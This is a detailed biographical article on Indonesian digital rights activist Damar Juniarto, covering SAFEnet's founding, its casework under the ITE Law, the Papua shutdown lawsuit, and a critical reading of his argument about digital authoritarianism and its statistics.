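# Damar Juniarto: Digital Rights Work in Indonesia and Southeast Asia, from SAFEnet to AI

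## Early media career, Indonesia's internet law and the founding of SAFEnet

Damar Juniarto is an Indonesian digital rights activist. He co-founded the Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet) in 2013, led it for about a decade, and later started PIKAT, a research centre on AI and democracy. Since 2008, Indonesia has had a law under which people can be imprisoned for posting a complaint on Facebook, and by 2017 the country had about 143 million internet users. Damar's career matters mostly because the law put so many people at risk. SAFEnet tracked and campaigned for people accused under it, and Damar often signed the organisation's statements. His later work on authoritarianism and AI grew out of those cases.

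The years before SAFEnet are poorly documented. The Jakarta Post's *Damar Juniarto*, a short biography for a panel on disinformation in August 2023, says he spent more than 15 years in advertising, media production and journalism before he turned to digital rights and public policy. It names no employer, job title, publication or civil society group from that time. It mentions opinion pieces in newspapers, journals and books, but gives no titles. If the 15 years ran up to 2013, they began around 1998, the year President Suharto fell, but this is a rough estimate based on a round number. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the outline is probably Damar's own account. The biography also calls him executive director of SAFEnet "since 2013", while the network's statements from 2014 to 2016 call him its regional coordinator.

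### How an online complaint becomes a criminal case

Much of Law No. 11 of 2008 on Electronic Information and Transactions (the ITE Law) concerns commerce. For instance, it gives electronic documents and signatures legal force. The problems came from a few articles on prohibited content. Article 27(3) made it a crime to intentionally and without right distribute, transmit or make accessible electronic information containing insult or defamation. Article 28(2) did the same for information meant to stir up hatred or hostility over ethnicity, religion, race or membership of a group. *Jalan Terjal Memperjuangkan Hak-hak Digital* (Juniarto, Muhajir and colleagues, 2019), SAFEnet's first annual report on digital rights, found that defamation was the most common charge under the law, followed by hate speech.

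Indonesia's Criminal Code already punished defamation, and the ITE Law mainly added harsher penalties for defamation online. A defamatory leaflet carried at most 16 months in prison, while the same words online carried up to six years, a fine of up to one billion rupiah, or both. The six-year maximum also made pretrial detention possible, because Indonesian criminal procedure allowed it for offences that carried five years or more. Someone who felt insulted could take a printout to the police, who could open an investigation and name a suspect, and the suspect could be detained before any court had considered whether the words were defamatory.

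In August 2008 Prita Mulyasari, who lived in Tangerang, just west of Jakarta, went to Omni International Hospital with a fever. Doctors treated her for dengue based on a blood test, but the hospital then revised the result, and she left convinced that they had misdiagnosed her. She described the episode in an email to friends, who passed it on until it reached public mailing lists. The hospital sued her for damages and reported her to the police. In May 2009 prosecutors put her in a women's prison on charges that included Article 27(3). They held her for about three weeks, until a public outcry led to her release.

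In December 2009 an appeal court in the civil case ordered Prita to pay the hospital 204 million rupiah, and supporters around the country collected far more than that in coins. Later that month the Tangerang District Court acquitted her on the criminal charges. Prosecutors appealed, and in 2011 the Supreme Court convicted her and gave her a suspended six-month sentence. It overturned the conviction on a further review in September 2012, four years after the email.

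Her case was famous but not unusual. In *Protecting Freedom of Expression & Digital Rights*, SAFEnet counted at least 74 people who faced cases under the ITE Law from 2008 to 2014, 92% of them for defamation under Article 27(3). About 36% of the cases followed criticism of a government body or a report of possible corruption. Another 40% followed complaints about a service, as Prita's did. Many of these cases therefore involved consumer complaints rather than the political dissent that the phrase "freedom of expression" brings to mind.

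### The case for the law and the case against it

In 2009 the Constitutional Court accepted the government's defence of Article 27(3), which journalists and rights groups had asked it to strike down. The judges reasoned that the constitution protects a person's honour and good name as well as free speech, and that an insult online travels further than one spoken in a room. They added that the article had to be read together with the Criminal Code, under which the offended person has to file the complaint. Juniarto and colleagues report that officials justified the related power to block websites by pointing to fake news, radical ideology and pornography.

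Critics mostly accepted that reputations deserve protection, but objected to imprisoning people for defamation. SAFEnet and ICT Watch, an Indonesian group that promotes responsible internet use, made this case in an early joint position, *STOP IMMEDIATELY, Freedom of Speech Silencing Practice in Cyber Space*. They argued that many countries leave defamation to the civil courts, and that officials and other powerful people in Indonesia were using Article 27(3) to silence their critics. They cited 32 such cases from ELSAM, a Jakarta human rights institute, and complained that parliament's legislative agenda for 2009–2014 did not include revising the law.

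SAFEnet accepted some restrictions. In their 2019 report, Juniarto and colleagues treated hate speech and child pornography as content that a state may limit under international standards. They argued that when a blocked site is criminal, the authorities should also arrest the people behind it, who would otherwise build another. They objected to blocking without a clear legal basis, a published reason or a procedure.

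When SAFEnet published figures in 2016 showing a steep rise in cases, Imdadun Rahmat, the chairman of the National Commission for Human Rights, told The Jakarta Post (2016) that expression was much freer than under Suharto's New Order regime. In the same article, Damar linked what happened online to repression in daily life. Both men could be right. The New Order is a low standard for free expression, and a country can be much freer than that while prosecuting more people each year under a statute that Suharto never had.

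### The amendments of 2016 and 2024

Parliament has amended the law twice. Law No. 19 of 2016 cut the maximum penalty for defamation to four years in prison and a fine of 750 million rupiah, which took the charge below the usual threshold for pretrial detention. It also wrote the complaint requirement into the statute. The maximum sentence for hate speech stayed at six years. The shorter defamation sentence helped defendants, but the same amendment let officials block prohibited content directly, and Freedom House, the American democracy watchdog, judged that it widened the defamation clause instead of bringing it into line with international standards. Detentions also continued. Freedom House cites a businessman whom the authorities detained over a private Facebook message in 2017 asking someone to repay a debt. Police who wanted to hold a suspect could still use articles with heavier sentences.

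Law No. 1 of 2024 went further on defamation, replacing Article 27(3) with a new Article 27A, which covers attacks on another person's honour or good name through an accusation meant to be made public. The maximum penalties fell to two years in prison and a fine of 400 million rupiah, and the law now exempts statements made in the public interest or in self-defence. Only the victim can complain, and the victim cannot be a legal entity. Under that rule, Omni International could not have reported Prita to the police, although her doctors still could have. In April 2025, the Constitutional Court narrowed the article again by ruling that "another person" excludes government institutions, companies and people in their official positions.

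That meets a fair amount of what SAFEnet had asked for a decade earlier, though defamation remains a crime. The network's complaints shifted to other issues. It joined eight other groups from the region in a statement that described the second revision as fuelling online repression, and SAFEnet's *#IndonesiaGelap* called on the government and parliament to revise Article 40A, which covers the state's authority over content moderation.

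### Fifteen people in Bali

SAFEnet began while Article 27(3) still carried a maximum sentence of six years in prison. According to SAFEnet's anniversary post (2017), 15 bloggers, journalists, lawyers and activists formed the network in Bali on 27 June 2013. The post does not name them. Juniarto and colleagues describe the founders slightly differently, as bloggers, journalists, internet governance experts and activists, and write that they were responding to a wave of prosecutions of internet users after the ITE Law took effect.

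Damar and Donny B.U. were among SAFEnet's founders. Donny, a former technology journalist, had started ICT Watch in 2002, and both Goethe-Institut's *Donny B.U* and a 2014 biography from Cyber Dialogue list him as a co-founder of SAFEnet. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital surveillance and censorship, called SAFEnet "an organization initiated by ICT Watch". Citizen Lab was a partner of ICT Watch, so it was in a position to know, but it may have seen SAFEnet mainly through ICT Watch. ICT Watch probably did much to get SAFEnet started, and Damar probably became its public face within the first year. Donny later became an adviser on digital literacy and internet governance to the communications minister, whose ministry runs the blocking system that SAFEnet criticises.

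SAFEnet was founded as a regional network, although the grievance behind it was an Indonesian law. Yusof (2025), in *Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network*, links its founding to the growing criminalisation of online expression across Southeast Asia. News from June 2013 supports this link, with other countries also restricting online expression under their own laws. Vietnam had arrested three prominent bloggers in less than a month, as Palatino (2013) reported for the citizen media network Global Voices in *Latest posts by Mong Palatino from June, 2013*. In Singapore, an estimated 2,000 people rallied on 8 June against a new licensing scheme for news websites. Malaysian authorities arrested a woman over a Facebook post about the king and said she might face charges under the Sedition Act of 1948, according to Citizen Lab's *Southeast Asia CyberWatch* (2013).

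The membership took longer to become regional, if it ever did. SAFEnet's *Meet Our Freedom of Expression Defenders 2016 !* (2016) lists the network's members in 11 cities, from Palembang to Ambon, all in Indonesia. Damar and Donny are both listed under Jakarta. In its early years SAFEnet was an Indonesian group that took up cases abroad and worked with partners there.

### First statements, at home and abroad

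The earliest item on the network's website is a report on the Internet Governance Forum, the annual United Nations meeting on how the internet should be run, held in Bali in October 2013. Citizen Lab's *Islands of Control, Islands of Resistance* records several pointed questions that Indonesian civil society had for its government around that forum about Trust+ Positif, the ministry's list of sites for internet providers to block: which legislation governed it, who would pay for the screening, and what remedy the owner of a wrongly blocked site had. The statement against Article 27(3) came next.

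In March 2014 SAFEnet took up the case of Truong Duy Nhat, a Vietnamese blogger and former journalist for state-run newspapers. Police had arrested him in May 2013, about a month after he wrote on his blog that the Communist Party's leader and the prime minister should resign. A court in Danang sentenced him to two years in prison for "abusing democratic freedoms to infringe the interests of the state". SAFEnet's *Government of Vietnam, Stop Imprisoning Bloggers and Netizens in Vietnam* (2014) condemned the sentence within days and listed Damar as the contact. It had no visible effect, and an appeal court upheld the sentence that June. FIDH, the international human rights federation, reports that the court did not let Nhat defend the content of the 12 articles that had led to the prosecution.

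The Singapore case was more awkward for SAFEnet's position. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong sued Roy Ngerng, a hospital worker who had blogged about an "uncanny resemblance" between the management of the country's compulsory retirement savings and a criminal case over misappropriated funds. According to Human Rights Watch (2014), Ngerng apologised and quickly raised more than S$100,000 from the public, but lost his job. In its *Letter to Government of Singapore Regarding Roy Ngerng's Case* (2016), SAFEnet wrote that Ngerng owed S$180,000, to be paid in monthly instalments until 2033, and described the affair as harassment meant to warn other Singaporeans.

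The money that the letter calls a fine was the cost of losing a civil defamation suit. The difference matters because SAFEnet and ICT Watch had recommended civil suits for Indonesia in place of prison. Ngerng did not go to prison for the post about Lee, but he faced 17 years of payments. Decriminalising defamation would have spared Prita her three weeks in a cell, but it would not by itself have protected her from the 204 million rupiah. The early statements do not really address this problem.

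SAFEnet could offer people like Ngerng the support of allied organizations. Damar signed an appeal to United Nations human rights experts on the blogger's behalf, alongside the heads of ARTICLE 19, the Southeast Asian Press Alliance and the Association for Progressive Communications. SAFEnet's *Urgent Appeal regarding the matter of Mr. Roy Ngerng* asked the experts to take up alleged violations of his rights to expression and peaceful assembly. As a three-year-old network of volunteers, SAFEnet would have struggled to get much attention for such a request on its own.

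SAFEnet also opened its monitoring of Indonesian cases to the public on its third anniversary, in June 2016. At a three-day workshop in Jakarta that year, members studied how to investigate a free speech case and agreed on a five-year agenda that prioritised collecting data on violations across the region. The programme also covered privacy and online violence. The network had already held a public discussion in Jakarta around *Citizenfour*, the documentary about Edward Snowden's leaks on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. According to Citizen Lab, the audience debated whether privacy means the same thing in Asia as in the West.

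Those subjects did not fit easily under freedom of expression, and from 2018 SAFEnet used a broader term, digital rights. Juniarto and colleagues admit its meaning is unsettled. Their working definition is the human rights that guarantee every citizen can access, use, create and share digital media, and they narrow it to three areas. Access means people can reach websites and apps wherever they live and whatever their gender, sexual orientation or politics. Expression means they can voice opinions through digital media without legal threats. Safety means freedom from hacking, bullying, sexual harassment and surveillance. Prita's email falls under expression, the Trust+ Positif list under access, and the *Citizenfour* discussion under safety.

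## Leading SAFEnet: from free speech cases to digital rights

SAFEnet took on its wider programme in 2018, while it was still an informal network, and registered as an association in Denpasar, the capital of Bali, in January 2019. Juniarto and colleagues counted 35 volunteers in 19 cities that June. A year later, *The Rise of Digital Authoritarian* (Juniarto, Muhajir and colleagues, 2020) put the number at about 40 in 23 cities. The number seems to have stayed there, since it was still 40, with all the members' cities in Indonesia, when ADN (2022), a Seoul-based network of democracy groups, admitted SAFEnet as a member.

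SAFEnet's work grew more than its membership did. It began with monitoring, advocacy and solidarity for people in trouble over their online posts. According to SAFEnet's *About Us* (2020), the organization added security training for vulnerable groups in 2019. The training covers physical and psychological safety as well as devices and accounts, because someone whose home address is circulating online also faces risks offline.

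Damar was still regional coordinator when Islam interviewed him for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (*Muzzling free speech*, 2016). By November 2019 he was executive director, so the "since 2013" in his biography fits only his role as co-founder. He may have taken the new title when SAFEnet was legally registered, but the exact date is unclear. Both annual reports list Damar as the person in charge, above a coordinator, Anton Muhajir, and separate teams for access, expression and safety, so the figures in them are the work of a group.

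### What SAFEnet counts

For the first report, covering 2018, the teams analysed case data, interviewed some victims and then discussed the findings with vulnerable groups. For the second, covering 2019, they combined complaints sent to SAFEnet with police and court data and media monitoring. SAFEnet now takes complaints through an online form and a hotline.

How SAFEnet checks complaints is less clear. Damar told Islam that people had reported more than 200 internet users to the police for defamation or blasphemy since 2008, and that SAFEnet had checked the cases and found nothing that deserved either label. That is an advocate's judgement about what should count as defamation, and a court applying Article 27(3) could disagree. Juniarto and colleagues describe their methods but do not explain what evidence a complaint needs before they include it.

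They are much more open about how few cases reach them. Both reports set SAFEnet's numbers for ITE Law cases beside official ones:

| Year | Complaints to SAFEnet | Cases on the Supreme Court's website | Police investigations of social media accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 52 or 53 | 140 | 1,338 |
| 2018 | 25 | 292 | 2,552 |
| 2019 | 24 | 212 | 3,005 (to October) |

Between 2017 and 2018, SAFEnet's count halved while the court figure doubled, so SAFEnet's count alone would have shown the trend going in the wrong direction. Juniarto and colleagues call their data the tip of the iceberg and suggest the real total could be ten times higher.

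The official figures also have problems. The 212 cases came from a keyword search, and the team admits that some may have had nothing to do with criticism. The police total rose in 2019, but this does not by itself mean that more people were in trouble for criticising officials. Investigations into insults against public figures, authorities and institutions fell from nearly 1,200 in 2018 to 676 in 2019.

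SAFEnet's complaints are more useful for showing who accuses whom. Eight of the 25 cases in 2018 and eight of the 24 in 2019 were against journalists or media outlets, and public officials were among the most frequent accusers in both years. A palm oil company reported one of the journalists, Muhammad Yusuf, for defamation after he wrote 23 articles about its land conflict with villagers in South Kalimantan. He died in custody on 10 June 2018 after what police described as breathing trouble and chest pain.

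Juniarto and colleagues took the rise in such cases as a sign of growing pressure on the press. That may be right, but the rise could also reflect which cases reach SAFEnet, since journalists are more likely than other people to know it exists. SAFEnet's cases involving ordinary internet users fell from 30 in 2017 to four in 2018, and it seems unlikely that prosecutions of these users fell that sharply. SAFEnet's ties to the press grew closer in April 2019, when it joined nine other organisations in a Journalist Safety Committee. There it takes on the cases of journalists accused over personal posts, which the committee's own rules exclude.

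The figures for online gender-based violence have a similar problem. The first report contained 12 cases from 2012 to 2018, drawn from media coverage. In 2019 alone, SAFEnet received 60 complaints, but 44 of them came from Komnas Perempuan, the national commission on violence against women, which had started referring people to SAFEnet that July. Most of the increase reflects these referrals. Abuse may also have risen, since the commission's own count went from 97 to 281.

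### What help looked like

Of those 60 complaints, 45 concerned intimate images that someone had shared, or threatened to share, without consent. In 22 of the 45, the person making the threat wanted money or more images.

SAFEnet gave advice on digital security in 58% of cases and helped secure the victim's accounts or devices in 30%. It helped with a report to a platform in 17%, put the victim in touch with a legal aid office in 13% and helped the victim go to the police in 3%. In 35% it could only record the case, because contact had stopped. A volunteer network could not offer much more, and most of the people it helped lived too far away to meet.

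Victims had reasons to avoid the police. Some were afraid that their parents would find out, or could not face the cost and delay. One woman whom SAFEnet accompanied to a police station was traumatised by questions that blamed her for the threats against her. Others feared that the police would charge them under the ITE Law, as had happened in a famous case by 2019.

### Baiq Nuril

Baiq Nuril Maknun was a temporary employee at a state high school in Mataram, on the island of Lombok. The principal harassed her verbally, and she recorded one of their conversations. She gave the recording to a colleague who asked for it, and he passed it on. Her legal troubles began in March 2015. Prosecutors charged her under Article 27(1) of the ITE Law, which prohibits distributing indecent content.

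The Mataram District Court acquitted her, but prosecutors appealed. In 2018 the Supreme Court sentenced her to six months in prison and a fine of 500 million rupiah. But Juniarto and colleagues point out that the trial evidence showed that the colleague had distributed the recording. By the end of that year the public had donated 300 million rupiah towards the fine. Nuril had also reported the principal to the police, who dropped the case in January 2019 because they found too little evidence and there had been no physical contact.

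The Supreme Court rejected her request for a review on 4 July 2019. On 29 July President Joko Widodo granted her an amnesty, which spared her the prison term and the fine. SAFEnet lists her case among those it took up with partners. Its contribution is hard to separate from that of Komnas Perempuan, the donors and everyone else who campaigned for her, and Juniarto and colleagues do not describe what Damar personally did.

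The amnesty left Article 27(1) in force. The provision had nearly put a harassed woman in prison, but in another SAFEnet case it helped convict a harasser, which complicates the argument against it. A man had put Kennedy Jennifer Dhillon's phone number on fake dating profiles that advertised massages and sex. She gathered much of the evidence herself, and in 2019 a Jakarta court convicted him, partly under Article 27(1). SAFEnet regretted that the judges had not also used Article 32(1), on tampering with other people's electronic information.

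### The Papua shutdown in court

In mid-August 2019, racist abuse of Papuan students in the Javanese cities of Malang and Surabaya set off protests across Papua and West Papua, at the eastern end of Indonesia. Some turned violent. On 19 August the communications ministry slowed the internet in parts of both provinces for several hours. On 21 August it cut off data services in all 42 of their cities and districts, and it kept the shutdown in place in six of them from 4 to 9 September. The ministry said it was stopping false information and helping to restore security. Juniarto and colleagues objected that a shutdown also prevents journalists from checking what is true, which leaves only the government's account.

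SAFEnet and its allies first tried a petition and, according to EngageMedia (2020), a meeting at the ministry. In November 2019 they went to the Jakarta State Administrative Court, which hears complaints against government actions. The plaintiffs, the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI) and SAFEnet, asked the court to declare that the ministry and the president had acted unlawfully. Seven organisations formed the legal team.

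Much of the government's defence was procedural. Its lawyers argued that the suit was late and unclear, that the plaintiffs had no standing, and that the president was the wrong person to sue. The judges rejected these arguments and held that the president was answerable for failing to correct his subordinates.

To justify the shutdown, the ministry relied on Article 40(2b) of the ITE Law, which lets the government cut off access to electronic information with unlawful content. According to AJI's *Jakarta State Administrative Court Rules Government Internet Shutdown in Papua Unlawful* (2020), the judges held that this power covers particular content, not the network itself. The ministry also claimed discretion, the freedom officials have to act where the law provides no rule. The judges answered that officials must meet every one of several conditions to use discretion, and that the law did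 provide a rule. Indonesia has a statute on states of emergency, which the government had not invoked.

On 3 June 2020 the court declared all three stages of the shutdown unlawful and ordered the defendants to pay court costs of 457,000 rupiah, about US$32. VOI's *Blocking Internet In Papua, PTUN Jakarta Decides Jokowi And Menkominfo To Break* reported that the court had also ordered an end to shutdowns throughout Indonesia. The verdict that AJI and SAFEnet published contains no such order, and the state news agency, ANTARA, corrected its own report of the ruling. The verdict also did not cover a further shutdown around the Papuan town of Wamena in late September 2019. Muhammad Isnur, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said people who had suffered losses could sue for compensation once the ruling became final. The plaintiffs told Nurbaiti (2020), in *Papuan internet lawsuit intended to push for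 good governance*, that they had mainly wanted better policy in future.

In a separate case, the Constitutional Court considered whether Article 40(2b) needed tighter limits, and on 27 October 2021 seven of its nine judges sided with the government. In Global Voices' *Indonesian court allows internet blocking amid social unrest* (2021), Damar said that SAFEnet had wanted limits in line with international human rights standards, and that he expected more restrictions without them. Global Voices overstated the decision by describing it as overturning the 2020 ruling, because the Constitutional Court reviews statutes and does not hear appeals from administrative courts. The finding about August and September 2019 still stood, but the article behind the shutdown remained unchanged.

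### From shutdowns to orders for platforms

By then the government could also restrict speech less visibly, by ordering platforms to remove it. Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 requires online platforms to register with the communications ministry and to remove prohibited content within 24 hours of an order, or four hours if the ministry calls the matter urgent. Prohibited content includes anything "disturbing the public". Juniarto (2023), in *Practices and Regulation of Content Moderation in Indonesia*, called the regulation and its 2021 amendment the most invasive of digital rights. He objected that platforms had almost no time to assess an order and that the regulation did not define urgency. According to his slides, Indonesia asked Google to remove 254,461 items in the first half of 2021, nearly all of them at the ministry's request.

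In 2022 the ministry blocked eight platforms that had not registered. SAFEnet responded with #BlokirKominfo ("block the ministry"), a campaign of online protest, street protest and litigation. Damar had worried for some time about what the state does with users' personal data, and he also objected that the regulation lets officials demand it in the name of oversight.

### Personal data as more than property

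In 2019 the Home Affairs Ministry, which keeps Indonesia's population register, was criticized for agreements that gave 1,227 public and private institutions access to it. The ministry said that companies could not see everything, but did not explain what the limits were. That December it signed another agreement, with the company VeriJelas, for checking identity numbers and biometric data. SAFEnet argued that the ministry should first tell people that a third party would have access to their data, and that giving a third party access without their consent probably violated their privacy.

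In November 2019, Indonesia had only a draft of a general data protection law. Gandhi, Aisyi and Isabella (2019) asked Damar about the draft in an interview for the student publication *Balairung*. He said that it treated personal data as a kind of property, so misuse would be an economic loss, remedied by a legal claim, a fine or an administrative penalty. He thought this overlooked physical security, since people can use personal data to find and attack someone. He thought it also overlooked political harm, and cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used data from a Facebook quiz to profile voters and try to influence how they voted.

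SAFEnet's first annual report describes two cases that are good evidence for the point about security, and a fine for misusing property would hardly address either. In one, a Facebook page published the names, addresses and phone numbers of people it accused of insulting Islam, and action against them typically followed within two to five days. In the other, Tjahjo Kumolo, a home affairs minister, sent the identity card data of the human rights lawyer Veronica Koman to a WhatsApp group of journalists.

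But Damar's proposal was narrower than his argument. He told *Balairung* that the law needed to protect sensitive data, such as health records or a mother's name, and that a person's own name was public. Much of what the Facebook page had published, though, was ordinary contact information, which became dangerous because of who was reading it.

Parliament passed a Personal Data Protection Law in 2022. *SAFEnet and Civil Society Dynamics in Expanding Digital Public Space in Indonesia* (Pohan, Lumban Gaol and Amanda, 2025) credits SAFEnet with contributing to the law but warns that it also gives the state openings for control. The study used only published documents, which are better evidence of SAFEnet's participation than of its effect on the law.

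### The handover

Damar received two honours in his last years as director, according to his biography in The Jakarta Post. Indonesia's Press Council gave him an award in 2021 for promoting press freedom, and the technology publication Rest of World named him one of its 100 changemakers in 2022. He still signed his slides as executive director on 30 August 2023.

His successor was Nenden Sekar Arum, who had worked on both of the early annual reports and later ran SAFEnet's freedom of expression division. Indoleft's *Documents containing the term 'Safenet'*, a list of translated Indonesian news, includes a 2024 article in which Nenden, as executive director, opposed a government threat to block the social media platform X. The handover therefore took place between the end of August 2023 and some point in 2024, though the exact date and the reason are unclear. Damar later founded PIKAT.

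## Digital authoritarianism: Damar's argument and regional work

While still running SAFEnet, Damar began to argue that the prosecutions, hacked accounts and internet shutdowns were part of one pattern, which he called digital authoritarianism. SAFEnet had already used the phrase in the title of its report on 2019, published in 2020. He makes the argument most fully in *A COVID-19 power grab* (Juniarto, 2022), a July 2022 essay for EngageMedia, a media and technology non-profit.

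He took his definition of digital authoritarianism from the policy researchers Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole, who define it as authoritarian regimes' use of digital technology to "surveil, repress, and manipulate" people at home and abroad. Damar discusses each of the three verbs in turn and argues that COVID-19 gave the Indonesian government a chance to do more of each. That September he published a footnoted version in issue 33 of Kyoto Review of Southeast Asia. It repeats much of the material but has no formal definition and adds a section on shutdowns.

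### Surveillance, repression and manipulation

Damar begins his argument about surveillance with a police order of 4 April 2020, which told officers to patrol the internet for COVID-19 hoaxes and insults to the president and the government. He cites Amnesty International's count of at least 57 people arrested for spreading "false news". SAFEnet's *Indonesia Digital Rights Situation Report 2020* (Sanjaya, Banimal and colleagues, 2021) describes a man in the Riau Islands who posted a meme of President Joko Widodo, with a caption saying that people would be watching if he stole from the COVID-19 fund. Police arrested the man four days after the order and charged him with hate speech.

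In February 2021 the police added a "virtual police" unit, which messages social media users to tell them that a post is unlawful and they should delete it. According to the essay, the unit warned 89 accounts between February and March. The Kyoto Review article reports 125 alerts and three detentions between 23 February and 11 March. Damar does not explain the difference, though the larger figure may include posts that police flagged without sending a warning.

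Either number is tiny in a country with about 200 million internet users, so his argument depends on the fear that the warnings create. A case in Amnesty International's *Silencing Voices, Suppressing Criticism* (2022) supports his argument. In March 2021 police arrested a man from Slawi, in Central Java, over an Instagram comment saying that all Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the president's son and mayor of Solo at the time, knew was how to be given a position. Gibran had not filed a complaint, although the law requires one, and police released the man after he deleted the comment and apologised.

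The evidence on PeduliLindungi, the government's contact-tracing app, is weaker. Citizen Lab found that the app collected network addresses that contact tracing did not need and sent users' locations to the developers' servers. The government later turned the app into a vaccine pass for malls and shops. But after SAFEnet and 12 other groups complained in June 2020, the government added a privacy policy. The communications ministry also said a later version had better permissions than the one Citizen Lab tested. Damar gives no example of officials using the app's data against a critic.

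Damar classes ITE Law charges and digital attacks as repression. In his best example of a charge, the presidential chief of staff, Moeldoko, reported two Indonesia Corruption Watch researchers for defamation in September 2021, after they published a study alleging that officials were involved in promoting the drug Ivermectin during the pandemic. As an example of a digital attack, he cites the case of Ravio Patra, a critic of the pandemic response who was arrested over a message that rights groups say hackers sent from his account. He also cites the news site Tirto, where a hacker deleted articles critical of the intelligence agency's role in that response.

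Manipulation is mostly the work of buzzers, the Indonesian term for people who push a political message on social media, often for pay and through fake accounts. In June 2020, some local governments wanted lockdowns, but according to Damar, central government agencies recruited influencers to promote the "New Normal", a policy of resuming daily life with health precautions, while buzzers harassed critics and doxed them (published their personal details). He attributes the finding that the government used buzzers in this way to a Diponegoro University report. The Kyoto Review article cites a 2019 Diponegoro report, which is too early to cover COVID-19, and a 2021 study by the university and three other institutions, which could cover it.

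The Kyoto Review article includes firmer evidence of the state's role, a police order that the essay leaves out. The order dates from 2 October 2020, when many Indonesians were protesting against the Job Creation Law, which critics saw as a threat to workers and the environment. It officially instructed officers to influence public debate by spreading counter-narratives. The state's role in the use of buzzers is harder to establish because, by Damar's own account, their money comes from politicians, parties and businesspeople.

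Besides the 2019 Papua shutdown, the Kyoto Review article lists four suspected slowdowns in Papua and West Papua in 2020 and 12 outages in 2021, eight of them allegedly linked to military operations. SAFEnet could not confirm that any of the 2020 slowdowns was deliberate, because it lacked the equipment to investigate. SAFEnet's *Laporan Situasi Hak-hak Digital Indonesia 2021* (Sanjaya, Banimal and colleagues, 2022) says that outages in Ilaga and Boven Digoel came after fighting escalated, but the state-owned company Telkom blamed others on a broken undersea cable, tree felling and digging with heavy machinery.

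### Where the figures come from

The essay's figures for defamation charges contain significant errors. Damar writes that charges under the ITE Law's defamation clause rose from 24 in 2012 to 84 in 2020 and 91 in 2021. SAFEnet's figure of 24 is for 2019. Its figure of 84 covers every criminal case over online speech that it recorded in 2020, and only 22 of those cited the defamation clause. The 91 probably comes from Amnesty International's annual report, which counted that many cases under the whole ITE Law in 2021. Amnesty's count for 2020 was higher, at 119, according to VOI's *23 Years Of Reform, Amnesty Highlights Narrowing Civil Liberties Space* (2021).

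| Count | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damar's essay: defamation charges | (24, dated 2012) | 84 | 91 |
| SAFEnet: criminal cases over online speech | 24 | 84 | 30 |
| Amnesty International: ITE Law cases | – | 119 | 91 |

The essay therefore seems to combine SAFEnet's figure for 2020 with Amnesty's for 2021, which makes the numbers appear to rise. Both counts fell in 2021, Amnesty's by about a quarter and SAFEnet's by more than half. This looks like carelessness, since SAFEnet had published the lower figure five months earlier in a report that names Damar as the person in charge.

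Fewer cases do not necessarily mean less repression. SAFEnet argued that the cases in 2021 were more political because activists were the largest group among the accused for the first time since the law passed in 2008, and public officials were the most frequent accusers. This argument is reasonable, but it does not appear in the essay, and it is based on only ten activists out of 38 people.

The essay's totals for digital attacks, 147 in 2020 and 193 in 2021, match SAFEnet's reports, but its 2021 average of 12 a month does not. That was the average for 2020. The 2021 average was about 16 a month, as both SAFEnet's report and the Kyoto Review article state. SAFEnet's report also misstates the increase between the two years as 38%, when it was 31%.

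The Kyoto Review article also says there were eight attacks a month "in previous years", although SAFEnet only began documenting them in 2020. The number probably comes from SAFEnet's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Indonesia*, an article Damar wrote in December 2020, in which he compares a monthly average of eight attacks with a surge that October.

A bigger problem is that both 2022 articles say almost all the attacks in 2020 were related to critics of government policy. Government bodies were the largest single group of victims, with 38 of the 147 attacks. During the protests against the Job Creation Law, hackers defaced at least 12 government websites with messages rejecting the law. Activists, journalists, students and civil society groups together accounted for about 57% of the attacks that year.

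In 2021, 58% of attacks targeted critical groups. According to The Jakarta Post's *Cyberattacks on the rise in 2021* (2022), Damar told a webinar that attacks were "becoming increasingly political" because more than half targeted such groups. By that measure, attacks were about as political as in 2020. The mistake may come from SAFEnet's report on 2020, which gives the critics' share as 45% but leaves out the students.

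Some of the rise from 147 to 193 probably reflects better reporting. SAFEnet opened its channels for reporting digital attacks in 2020, and more victims probably knew about them a year later. SAFEnet acknowledges that more intensive monitoring partly explains a similar rise in the cases of online gender-based violence it recorded, from 60 in 2019 to 620 in 2020.

But better reporting would not explain why the attacks cluster around political disputes. In 2020, attacks peaked at 41 in October, when parliament passed the Job Creation Law. In 2021, they peaked at 34 in September, during a dispute over employees whom the Corruption Eradication Commission had dismissed for failing a civics test. Attackers targeted at least 15 of those former employees that month. In most cases, the police have not identified who was responsible. The timing is good evidence that people target critics during political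 disputes, but much weaker evidence that the government directs the attacks.

### Authoritarianism in an electoral democracy

Widodo responded to this kind of criticism in August 2022 by saying that Indonesian democracy was already "very, very liberal" and that people insulted the president every day. The police presented their virtual unit as a way to reduce prosecutions by educating people first and using the ITE Law as a last resort. In June 2021 the police chief, the attorney general and the communications minister issued joint guidelines on how to apply the law. That October Widodo granted an amnesty to Saiful Mahdi, a lecturer in Aceh who had been sentenced to three months in prison for criticising his university in a WhatsApp group.

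The man in the Riau Islands was arrested for something much milder than the insults Widodo described. Widodo still had a point, because the police never contact most people who insult the president online. In one case in South Sulawesi, police told SAFEnet's researchers that they did not know about the guidelines, and they continued the prosecution.

Surveys also provide evidence against the president. Amnesty cites polls by the Indonesian Survey Institute in which the share of people reluctant to voice dissenting political opinions rose from 17% in 2014 to 43% in 2019. This is probably the best evidence for Damar's broader claim, because it does not depend on who contacts SAFEnet. But the increase came before the pandemic, so it fits poorly with the idea of a COVID-19 power grab.

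In a 2024 paper for the Hamburg research institute GIGA, the political scientist Andreas Ufen agrees with much of Damar's account but is more careful about the numbers. He writes that greater use of the ITE Law does not necessarily mean more restriction of civil society, but that obviously political prosecutions have soared, though he gives no yearly count of them. For digital attacks he relies on SAFEnet, whose total reached 302 in 2022, so his independent judgement is based partly on the same data as Damar's.

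Ufen calls the problem digital repression, which he defines, following Steven Feldstein, as surveillance, coercion or manipulation meant to deter activities or beliefs that challenge the state. This term fits Indonesia better than "digital authoritarianism" because it doesn't require the government to be authoritarian. Freedom House credits the country with significant pluralism and several peaceful transfers of power since 1998. The introduction to the Kyoto Review issue, which Thai E-News (2022) reposted, calls Indonesia "a democratic state" with subtler methods. Damar's own essay notes that Indonesia rose from 64th to 52nd in the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index in 2021.

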